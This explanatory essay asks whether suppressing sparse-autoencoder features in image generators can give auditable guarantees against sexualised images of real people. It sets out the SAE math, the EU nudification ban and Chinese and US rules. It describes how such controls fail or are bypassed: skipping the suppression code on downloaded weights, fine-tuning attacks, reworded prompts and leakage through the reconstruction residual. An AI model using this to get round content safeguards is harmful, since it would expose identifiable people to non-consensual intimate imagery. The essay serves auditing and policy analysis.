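# Can suppressing a generative model's internal features give auditable guarantees that it follows a content policy?

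## Content policies, internal features and four meanings of a guarantee

A content policy is a set of rules on what a generative model may produce, imposed by law or by the provider, the party that puts the AI system on the market. Feature suppression is one of the newer ways providers enforce such rules. While the model runs, extra code finds the internal signals that go with forbidden content and holds them at zero or another fixed value. Supporters hope this will be easier to audit than the alternatives, because it acts on named parts of the model that an outsider could inspect. Deployers (in EU law, the parties that use an AI system under their own authority) want to know exactly what the provider has promised them, and regulators want to know whether the promise holds.

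Suppose a company runs a service that generates pictures from a typed description, or from an uploaded photograph and an instruction. The company forbids sexualised pictures of identifiable people. This rule has legal weight in Europe, where a ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Earlier that year, users of Grok, the AI assistant on X, generated thousands of nude images of people, some of them minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

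### Where the company can enforce its rule

The company can act before the model exists by leaving material out of the training data. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the maker of the FLUX image models filters out several categories of nude and pornographic pictures, along with known child abuse material. The filter has to be a good deal broader than the policy, because a model that has learned faces from one set of lawful pictures and nude bodies from another may combine them into a picture the policy forbids.

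The company can also leave the model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs. The service described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* does this, in addition to some data filtering. A language model screens each request before generation starts. A second model screens every text and image that enters the generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. A separate model that judges an output and can block it is called an output classifier.

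Feature suppression acts between these two points. It leaves the training data and the prompt unchanged, and alters the numbers that the model computes while generating a picture.

Engineers can also edit the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes and that stay the same for every request. In work on image generators, weight editing is usually called concept erasure, though the term covers any method meant to stop a generator from producing a chosen concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) lists 26 representative methods, 20 of which edit weights. Many continue the training until the edited model responds to the unwanted phrase ("Van Gogh", say) as the original model responds to a more general one ("artist"). Others achieve a similar result with one direct calculation on selected weight matrices. Black Forest Labs also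 fine-tunes its models after the main training run to suppress certain concepts.

An edit to a model's weights is saved in the model file, so anyone who downloads that file gets the edit and doesn't have to turn it on. Feature suppression doesn't change the weights, so it has to run as extra code on every request. It is therefore easy to switch off for a comparison, but also easy to leave off by mistake.

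### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the text so far to compute the probability of each possible next token, then picks one.

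Both kinds of model pass long lists of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers a layer computes for a particular request are its activations. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion whose activations form a 16-by-16 grid, with 1,280 numbers at each position. Each position corresponds to a patch of the picture.

Most of those 1,280 numbers don't correspond to a single concept, such as nudity or faces. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that single neurons often fire on seemingly unrelated inputs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) started from the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. The more strongly the concept is present, the further the activation extends in that direction. A feature is a direction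 that tends to be active when a particular concept is present. A second hypothesis, superposition, explains why one neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, so a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it allows some overlap between them.

To find these directions, researchers record a large number of activations and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes one number per feature:

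$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Its decoder turns those numbers back into an approximate activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the two $b$ terms are what the SAE learns. The function $\sigma$ is often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and it is the direction of feature $i$, while $z_i$ measures how active that feature is. In the simplest version, training minimises

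$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Templeton and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model then in commercial use. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, and in all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

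In this 2024 result, the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionary failed to capture up to 35%. The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reproduce, $x - \hat{x}$, is called the reconstruction residual. Reconstruction accuracy is also not a sufficient test of a dictionary. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two current image generators and found that a dictionary can reconstruct activations very well even when much of it goes unused.

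### Holding a feature at a fixed value

Once the company has an SAE for its image model, it can pick a set $S$ of features that go with sexual content, choose a value $c_i$ for each, and intervene while the model runs. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, give the general recipe. Encode the activation to get $z$. Replace the chosen entries with their set values and leave every other entry alone, which gives $z'$. Decode the result, add back the reconstruction residual, and pass the sum on to the next layer:

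$$x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b_{\text{dec}} + (x - \hat{x})$$

A value of zero switches a feature off. A negative value pushes the activation in the opposite direction, which is roughly what the SAeUron method does. The code repeats the operation at every image position and denoising step in a diffusion model, and at every token in a language model.

Because the decoder is linear, nearly everything in that formula cancels, and what remains is short:

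$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in S} (c_i - z_i)\, d_i$$

So the intervention adds or subtracts a few known directions. If a nudity feature has the value 4 on some patch and the company has set it to 0, the code subtracts four times that feature's direction from the patch and changes nothing else about the patch at that layer.

Adding the residual back preserves the parts of each activation that the SAE cannot reproduce. Without it, the service would draw worse images, even of landscapes and cats. But any forbidden content in the residual also passes through unchanged.

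The company also has to know which features to put in $S$. Xu and colleagues pair each feature with the 64 image patches, from 64 different pictures, on which it is most active. A person can judge from these patches whether "bare skin" is a fair label. The patches are evidence about when a feature is active, but Xu and colleagues warn that they do not establish whether turning the feature up or down will control what the model draws, so an experiment is needed to test that.

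This control appeals to auditors because it is a short list of features, each with a label, example patches and a fixed value. An inspector can review the list before launch, object to an entry or ask why something is missing. The company can compare pictures generated from the same prompt and starting noise with the control on and off, and it can log the list's version and the feature values for every picture. Cywiński and Deja contrast this with fine-tuning, which gives little understanding of how the model has changed. A classifier can also be switched off and logged, but its verdict comes from another large network whose internal workings are unlabeled. If the listed features really are the ones through which the model produces sexual content, a regulator could inspect the cause of compliance instead of sampling its effects, which is not possible with a classifier.

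### What "guarantee" can mean

Suppose the company announces that its feature controls guarantee compliance with the rule on sexualised pictures. The claim could mean any of four things, which differ in who could check them.

The kind of access an auditor has matters here, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms for it. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune the model. There are many levels in between, including what the paper calls de facto white-box access, where the auditor can run any test on the internals but cannot copy the weights. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, data and details of deployment.

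The weakest guarantee the company could mean is an *execution claim*, that the stated control was running when the service made this particular picture. A user cannot check this, because a picture of a clothed person looks the same whether the control removed something or the model was never going to draw anything else. Black-box access also hides which components a system contains, as Casper and colleagues point out. Checking the claim requires the company's logs and deployment settings, and some reason to believe them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, which differ greatly on this point. At the lowest level, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At the next, they confirm over a period of months that the system they tested is the one the public uses. Only the highest level adds tamper-evident logs and hardware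 attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from the machine about what it ran. According to the proposal, that level might be feasible in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

An execution claim about a picture is false if the server that generated the picture skipped the suppression step. This can happen without bad faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "configuration drift" for changes that leave an earlier audit out of date, such as when a company changes a filter threshold or sends some users to a different model at certain times of day.

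The company could instead make an *internal-state claim*: the chosen features stayed at their set values. To check this, an auditor needs white-box access, or its de facto version, to read activations while the model draws. A single reading away from the set value, at any patch or step that the claim covers, refutes it. The claim needs careful wording because the code writes a zero into $z'$, but an auditor who runs the encoder again on the edited activation $x'$ may not get a zero back. With a ReLU encoder and a single suppressed feature, the second reading is the original value times $1 - w_i \cdot d_i$, where $w_i$ is the feature's row in the encoder matrix (or zero, if that product is negative). If $w_i \cdot d_i$ is 0.8, the second reading is a fifth of the original. Later layers can also recompute something similar. "The features were at zero" may therefore be true only of the number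 that the code wrote, so an auditor should ask whether the log contains that number or the activation that the model went on to use.

A *tested-output claim* is that forbidden content appeared at no more than a stated rate in a stated test. It doesn't concern the model's internals, so almost anyone with black-box access, including a rival, a journalist or a regulator, can repeat the test if they have the prompts, the settings and a way of judging the pictures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because the outputs are concrete evidence of how the particular system behaves.

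In a real example from OpenAI's card, 10.4% of the adversarial prompts in the sexual category led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. OpenAI says these findings apply to a fixed set of test prompts and the configuration it evaluated, and that the prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. The 0.52% figure is also less precise than it looks. The smallest test that would yield all the published figures for this category has 193 prompts and one failure, and one failure in 193 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an underlying failure rate of almost 3%.

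Someone also has to judge the pictures. When the outside firm Cinder ran tests for Black Forest Labs, human labellers considered whether a person was still identifiable from the prompt, the uploaded images or general knowledge. Two careful teams could judge this differently and get different rates from the same pictures.

A tested-output claim is honest but rather narrow, because it covers only the stated test. A new prompt from outside the test that defeats the service does not refute the claim. Refuting it would take a rerun of the same test with a clearly higher rate of policy violations.

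Most people take "guarantee" to mean the *adversarial claim*, that a stated class of attacker cannot obtain the forbidden content. A single success by an attacker of that class refutes the claim, but no number of failures proves it, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Testers can still raise or lower confidence in the claim if they have at least as much access as the attacker, and preferably more. Casper and colleagues argue that a system that withstands white-box attacks offers stronger assurance, because such attacks are better at finding rare failures.

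This claim depends heavily on which attackers it covers. The tests for Black Forest Labs used nearly 4,000 prompts, some with uploaded images, but the company says they could not directly measure what happens when someone modifies the model, for instance by further fine-tuning. That leaves out an important group of attackers for a company that publishes its weights. Feature suppression is even weaker against anyone who has downloaded the model, because they can choose not to run the code that suppresses the features. An adversarial claim for this method therefore makes sense mainly when the company keeps the model on its own servers.

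### How the first two claims can hold while the others fail

A user of the image service might obtain a sexualised picture of a real person even though the company's logs accurately record that the control was running and that every feature on the list stayed at zero at every denoising step.

Cui and colleagues distinguish a causal handle from a complete bottleneck. A set of features is a causal handle if changing it changes the behaviour. It is a complete bottleneck only if, with those features held in place, no permitted change to the rest of the activation can bring the behaviour back. The company can learn that it has a causal handle from an experiment that switches the control on and off. The execution and internal-state claims then establish that the company kept control of those features. The adversarial claim needs a complete bottleneck, which is a much stronger property.

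Suppressing features may fail to enforce the policy for several reasons. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) notes that an SAE's features are not guaranteed to be an exhaustive list, so the model may also represent sexual content in directions missing from the dictionary, or in features that nobody thought to include. A feature's label may correctly describe when the feature is active but be wrong about what it causes. The policy also does not match any one feature. A picture breaks the company's rule if it is sexualised *and* shows an identifiable person, and under the EU ban that person's consent matters too. Consent is a fact about the world outside the picture, so no direction in the activations can be relied on to represent it. The company therefore has to suppress something cruder, such as nudity in general, and accept that this will block some permitted pictures and miss some prohibited ones.

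A service can also score well when its feature control adds nothing. In a service like OpenAI's, where blocking accounted for 89.1% of the outcomes in the sexual category, a company might add a feature control, find a very low rate of forbidden pictures, and then get the same rate with the control off. A good score for the whole service is evidence for the feature control only if the tester can turn off the other safeguards and measure again. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists the ability to turn safety classifiers on and off among the access that auditors should have even at its lowest level.

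## What regulators ask providers to show

The strictest rule the image company faces is the EU ban on non-consensual intimate images, one of the prohibited practices listed in Article 5 of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council added the ban through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026), which mostly simplifies other parts of the Act.

Nudifiers, apps that undress people in photographs, had caused scandals in Europe for years, but Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, attributes the largest wave of public attention to Grok. X blocked Grok from undressing real people in January 2026, after an international outcry. The Brussels Times reports that the proposed ban was known as the "Grok amendment" when the member states discussed it.

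The pictures were enough to establish that something had gone wrong with Grok, without access to its internals. It is much harder to establish that a provider's safeguards now work, and for general-purpose services like Grok, compliance with the new rule depends on whether they do.

### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(ba) applies to AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) applies to systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material.

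The rule on intimate images is narrower than the company's own policy against "sexualised" pictures. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, limits the rule to lifelike depictions that reveal specified parts of the body or show sexual activity. The ban therefore doesn't cover cartoons, nudes of no particular person, or a realistic picture of a named actor in a bikini that reveals none of those parts. It also doesn't cover edits to an existing intimate picture unless they expose more of the body or change the sexual activity. Suppressing all nudity would block even the medical images that recital 12 expressly protects.

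One of the two ways a provider can break the ban is to market a system intended to make the forbidden material, as nudifiers usually are. Recital 12 allows for an app that makes intimate pictures of consenting people, provided it has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. Many nudifiers have no such method. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the most-visited sites appear to rely mainly on a checkbox or a pop-up warning.

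The other way to break the ban applies to systems with an innocent purpose, such as the company's image service. The provider breaks it if the system's design, training or functions make forbidden pictures a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system also lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the pictures and must correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. A model that could draw such pictures is therefore lawful if the safeguards around it are good enough, and the law doesn't require anyone to prove that the model has lost the ability. Under Recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability.

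Deployers face a much lighter rule. They break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency that uses the company's service for lawful pictures doesn't break it, even if the company's safeguards are poor or the service produces forbidden material by accident. But the agency would lose this protection if it built its own public app on the company's model and offered it under its own name, because under the AI Act's definitions it would be the app's provider. It would then need evidence about safeguards that only the company may have. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in an image is mainly a matter for criminal law.

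The maximum fine depends on the size of the firm (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For most companies it is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, it is whichever is lower, so a nudifier start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000.

### When safeguards are adequate

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards. Some shape the model before release, such as data cleaning and training the model to refuse. Others work on prompts and outputs while the service runs, including guardrails, classifiers and filters. The rest concern how the provider runs the service, such as restrictions on use, detection of abuse and a channel for complaints. Feature suppression isn't on the list. This matters little legally, because the list only gives examples of what safeguards "could include",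 but in practice the company would have to explain an unfamiliar method to a regulator who has no official description to compare it with.

Under the same recital, measures are adequate if they both align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material.

A company that relies on feature suppression alone would find it hard to show that it matches the state of the art, because other large providers filter data, screen prompts and check finished pictures. Koever mentions that OpenAI and Google block prompts that ask for a naked person, though users can get around the blocks. A company that dropped the other safeguards because its feature control looked more principled would have to show that its service was no worse without them. Feature suppression is far easier to defend as an extra layer.

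The execution claim is the easiest of the four to fit into this test and the least useful. The company needs records showing that the control was running, but a running control doesn't satisfy either condition by itself.

Neither the article nor the recital contains anything like the internal-state claim. If the company showed a regulator that forty nudity features had stayed at zero in every picture for a year, the regulator would still have to ask how often the service had produced forbidden pictures that year. The feature records couldn't replace that rate, though they might help explain why it was low or help engineers find the fault after a complaint.

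"Demonstrably" and "likelihood" both suggest a claim based on tested outputs. The recital doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate, which would determine how much testing the company has to do. If the limit were one forbidden picture per 10,000 adversarial prompts, the company would need about 30,000 independent test prompts with no failures to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that its rate was below the limit. If the limit were one per 100, it would need about 300. As a point estimate, OpenAI's published failure rate of 0.52% on its own adversarial sexual prompts is below the looser limit but about fifty times the stricter one.

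Under Recital 12, safeguards must also account for known and foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways around them that need no "significant technical modification". This covers users who rephrase a request, upload a different photograph or copy a trick from a forum, but probably not anyone who retrains the model or changes its activations directly. Attacks on the model's internals can still help the company find weak points, but a successful one would not by itself put the company in breach.

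The complaint that this standard is vague is largely justified. There are no numerical thresholds for "reasonable", "adequate" or "sufficiently". The recital's phrase "in each specific case", which qualifies the reduction in likelihood, could mean each system, each type of misuse or even each request. The article also sets a stricter standard than the recital. Under the article, safeguards must "reliably prevent" the outcome, while under the recital they need only make it sufficiently less likely. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but do not let a recital override an article, so a company that relied on the recital's softer wording would be taking a risk.

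The vagueness is also defensible, because requiring a fixed rate on a fixed test would encourage providers to train for the test, and one number is unlikely to suit both a medical imaging tool and a chatbot with millions of users. Some of the uncertainty may also be temporary. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so providers will have no final version for at least the first weeks of the ban.

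Feature suppression may suit the duty to correct misuse better than the duty to prevent it. When a user reports a forbidden picture, engineers can look for features that were active while the model drew it, add them to the list of suppressed features and rerun the same request, without retraining the model. A new prompt filter can be just as quick, however. Engineers would still have to test the model's outputs to find out whether the repair also stops the next version of the request.

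### Models that anyone can download

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from the prohibitions in Article 5. Under recital 12, what counts as a reasonable response to circumvention depends partly on how the provider releases and distributes its model, including whether the release is open-source. A provider that serves its model through a website can watch for misuse and close accounts, but a developer that publishes the weights cannot do either once people run the model on their own computers.

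Koever reports that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, had warned that making the original developers liable for every misuse by others would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large companies. By contrast, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and the "gateway" sites that send visitors to nudifiers. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography.

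The boundary also depends on how the AI Act defines an AI system. A model on its own is a component, and becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Article 5 prohibits systems, so the ban may cover even a simple app built on a model without covering the model's weights alone.

*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's study of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The study found that seven of nine leading image tools there would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and that only 3% of tools had any moderation. Mantzarlis found that at least two nudifier sites send users' photographs to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

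Feature suppression does very little to help the developer of an open model comply with the ban, because a user who runs the downloaded weights without the suppression code has modified nothing. If the plain model readily produces forbidden pictures, then producing them requires no "significant technical modification", and the developer can hardly count a control that most users never install. Concept erasure helps more, because a user who wants to undo an edit to the weights has to train the model further or load extra weights that someone else has trained. The article doesn't define "significant". Retraining sounds significant, but loading a small file from a public website may take one line of code.

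### Who may lawfully test

Outsiders can usually check a claim about tested outputs with only an account and a list of prompts. Forbidden sexual content is an exception, because a test that elicits it produces material that the law forbids.

Mantzarlis tested ten nudifier sites with a photorealistic picture of someone who did not exist, to avoid using a real person's photograph without consent. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This is strong evidence that the sites don't block nudity as such, but weaker evidence about whether they comply with the ban, which protects identifiable people. A site could in theory let artificial faces through and stop real ones. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full visibility into how the sites process uploaded images or a legal safe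 harbour for external tests with real photographs that people have donated.

Donated photographs can solve the problem for adults, because consent takes the picture outside the ban, but they can't solve it for child abuse material. The ban on such material has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which covers people with lawful grounds to handle it. According to recital 13, this includes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and evaluation, if the purpose is to assess whether a system complies with the ban. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from an international network of hotlines that receive reports of such material, also describes the defence as limited and mentions authorised testing as one possible use. Since the defence depends on national law, a test lawful in one member state might be a crime in another. The EU is also revising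 the underlying directive on child sexual abuse, and the Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement in June 2026 that still needs formal adoption.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill under which ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce child abuse imagery. Until then, developers risked prosecution for making or possessing images that a test might produce. The proposal also covered tests of protections against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, but it set no standard that models must meet. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on new offences covering nudification tools and other tools that create or share fake intimate images.

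These limits weaken the usual case for black-box testing, because only a few authorised people can check a provider's figure for child abuse material. Evidence from inside the model might be more useful here than anywhere else, because an auditor could in principle read the relevant features without generating a complete image. That evidence would still be indirect, since the model may have other ways to generate the content.

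### Who enforces the ban

National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Broadly, the AI Office supervises a system if the same corporate group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Commission also has authority over systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Grok on X seems to fit both descriptions. A small nudifier that runs on someone else's open model would normally fall to a national authority, and some countries had no such authority when the ban began.

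A week before the start date, 81 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to enforce the ban from the first day, without waiting for complaints. The Green members who started the initiative said in a press release that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed an authority, although the deadline was 2 August 2025 (Grüne, 2026). Belgium's telecoms regulator will probably take the role, but The Brussels Times reports that the country's parliament has not yet set a date to vote on the necessary law. Germany gave the task to its Federal Network Agency, which received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act.

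On the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites from Germany and Italy. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. One morning is too early to judge enforcement, and being able to reach a site doesn't show whether its safeguards are lawful. But these services offer to remove clothes from uploaded photographs, and many have a menu of sex acts, so an authority would have little need to examine their models' activations before opening a case.

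The European Commission began with the companies that help users find such apps. On 2 December it sent information requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. It also opened a complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises.

The AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding, and impose fines and periodic penalties. For systems on the largest platforms, it starts from the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. An inspector could use these powers to ask for the company's list of suppressed features, its logs, and a comparison of the model with suppression on and off, but the ban does not require the company to have such records ready.

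### Pass rates in China and removal duties in the United States

China has gone furthest in setting numerical thresholds for compliance with a content policy. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. The standard grew out of a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which set out sampling tests. Under that document, a provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also draws at least 300 questions that the service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95% of them. To check for excessive caution, the provider draws at least 300 harmless questions, and the service may refuse no more than 5% of them.

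Reviewers also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. A provider may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

Unlike the EU ban, these rules let a provider tell whether it has passed. But the bar for passing is rather low. A service that answers 15 of the 300 forbidden questions just passes, though its true failure rate could be about 8%. Providers can also build their own test banks within the required categories, so two services with the same score may not be equally safe. The output tests apply to the service as a whole, so a pass is no evidence that any single safeguard works.

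US federal law focuses on what happens after someone has made an image. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Shultz and colleagues point out that the UK has enacted the same deadline, while the EU's rules set no fixed time limit. A company could meet the US removal requirement by handling complaints well, without any safeguards in its model. The federal government has also tried to limit stricter state rules. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

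### The Code of Practice and access to internals

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) offers more than any other European text to an auditor who wants to look inside a model. Providers can voluntarily use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only this chapter of the Code. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Intimate images and child abuse material appear only among examples of other risks to consider. xAI's image model may well be outside the chapter. Signing would not settle the question of Article 5 in any case, because codes of practice create no presumption of conformity, as Recital 41 of the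 Digital Omnibus confirms.

Still, the chapter is much more specific than recital 12 about what makes evidence for a safeguard good. Its examples of mitigations include familiar ones, namely filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, fine-tuning the model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. They also include techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour, and a general category for other emerging methods. Feature suppression is again not mentioned, but it could count as an emerging method. To qualify as a high-assurance guarantee, it would need a number describing the model's behaviour, which a list of features held at zero does not provide.

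The chapter goes further than the ban on robustness. Signatories' safeguards have to be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a safeguard) and fine-tuning attacks. The Code therefore covers attacks that retrain the model, which the ban may not cover because they may count as a "significant technical modification" under Article 5. Signatories also have to consider whether anyone has circumvented or deactivated a safeguard, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. Deactivation is an obvious weakness to test in a control that runs as separate code.

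The chapter also says that evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model. This can include its activations, its gradients (numbers that measure how a small change inside the model would alter its output), and a version with as few safeguards as possible. With that access, an evaluator could compare the same model with and without feature suppression and look for other ways to make it produce the forbidden content. Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early search finds nobody suitable.

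Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European regulators can therefore obtain evidence about a model's internals in some cases, and under the Code evaluators should have it where appropriate. But neither the Code nor any of the other rules, in Europe, China, Britain or the United States, requires a provider to show that particular features stayed at particular values.

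## What can be proved about a suppressed feature

A provider can easily prove that a suppressed feature has the chosen value in the edited list of feature values, whatever the prompt, because the edit sets it directly. But a regulator cares about the picture, which also depends on the rest of the activation and all the later layers.

### What remains when the feature is zero

Suppose the later layers detect nudity in the simplest possible way, with a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Call the weights $a$, and suppose the model draws a nude figure whenever the sum is above 1. The activation after suppression is the decoded edited code plus the reconstruction residual. If the company has set feature $k$ to zero, the readout is therefore

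$$a \cdot x' = a \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \neq k} z_i\,(a \cdot d_i) + a \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

Suppression removes only the term $z_k\,(a \cdot d_k)$. The constant and the contributions of every other active feature and of the residual remain, and nothing in the construction keeps their total below 1.

In a small example, the activation has three numbers, with $a = (1, 0, 0)$ and $b_{\text{dec}} = 0$, so the readout is the first number. The two active features are the nudity feature, with direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and value 2, and a swimwear feature, with direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and value 1. The SAE fails to reproduce a remainder of $(0.5, 0.1, 0.2)$. The full activation is $(3.1, 0.9, 0.2)$, and suppressing the nudity feature changes it to $(1.1, 0.9, 0.2)$.

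| Part of the activation | Readout before suppression | Readout after suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity feature | 2.0 | 0 |
| Swimwear feature | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.1 | 1.1 |

The nudity feature is exactly zero, but the readout is still above its threshold. Neither the swimwear feature nor the residual alone would have been enough to exceed it.

The company could set the nudity feature to −0.2, which would bring the total down to 0.9. But the other contributions vary from picture to picture, and the same setting fails if the residual contributes 0.7. Alternatively, the company could suppress swimwear as well as nudity, which would bring the total to 0.5 but spoil lawful beach pictures. Discarding the residual instead would bring the total to 0.6 but make every picture worse.

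The residual, which suppression leaves unchanged, can be large in image generators. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) reports SAEs that explained between 30% and 83% of the variance in a generator's activations, depending on the layer, with a mean of 51%. The residual therefore held about half the variance on average.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the residual in three language models. They could predict about half of it with a linear function of the activation, and they interpret this as a sign that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Larger SAEs also tended to reconstruct poorly the same passages of text as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary may not help where the error is worst. They did not look for forbidden content in the residual, so their result makes a leak of this kind plausible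 but does not demonstrate one.

The swimwear feature contributed to the readout because its direction overlaps with $a$. Some overlap is normal when a model packs many features into few dimensions, and the SAE's training data can add more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two true features always occur together in that data, no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. An SAE trained on pictures in which nudity nearly always appeared in bedrooms might therefore learn a "bedroom" feature that partly represents nudity.

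### When the dictionary misses a true feature

In that example the SAE at least measured nudity correctly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied when this can be expected. They assume that each activation is a sum of true features, each with its own direction, and that there are more features than dimensions. If $D$ is the matrix of true directions and $s$ the list of true values, the activation is $Ds$. For certain regular arrangements of the directions, they prove that one of the best possible SAEs gives the readings

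$$\mathrm{ReLU}(D^{\top} D\, s)$$

These match $s$ only when the active features don't interfere with each other. In one of their examples, two features point in opposite directions along the same axis, with true values of 1.0 and 0.8. The activation contains only the difference, 0.2, so the SAE gives 0.2 for the first feature and 0 for the second. If the second feature were nudity, the company's log would show zero even before the control was applied. The error wouldn't show up in the residual either, because the SAE reproduces this activation perfectly.

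This is a little less alarming than it looks, because the next layer receives the same activation and can't recover the missing 0.8 from it either. It could recover the value only from another source, such as the prompt, which feeds into many layers of an image generator.

Another of their examples is a bigger problem for suppression. Three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, with true values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE encodes them as 0.3, 0 and 0. If the company has the first two on its list, the code subtracts 0.3 times the first direction and nothing for the second, whose encoded value is already zero. Encoding the edited activation again gives 0.15 for the second feature, which the first had been masking.

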